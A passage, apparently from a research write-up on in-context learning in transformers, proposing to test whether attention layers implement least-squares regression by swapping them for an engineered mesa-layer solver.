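$$\frac{C_{ab}}{n_b+1/\lambda},$$

the observed transition frequency with a little shrinkage. An improvement on text could come from better counting or recall of this kind.

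A solver that engineers build into the architecture is not a mesa-optimiser, because training did not produce it. To learn about ordinary transformers, researchers could take a trained language model and replace a group of its attention layers with a mesa-layer trained only to imitate them. Von Oswald and colleagues did something similar when they replaced softmax layers with linear ones in their synthetic models. Suppose the language model could still learn from new examples after this replacement, but not after an equally large replacement that could not solve a regression. That would be much better evidence that the original layers had been doing something like least squares.
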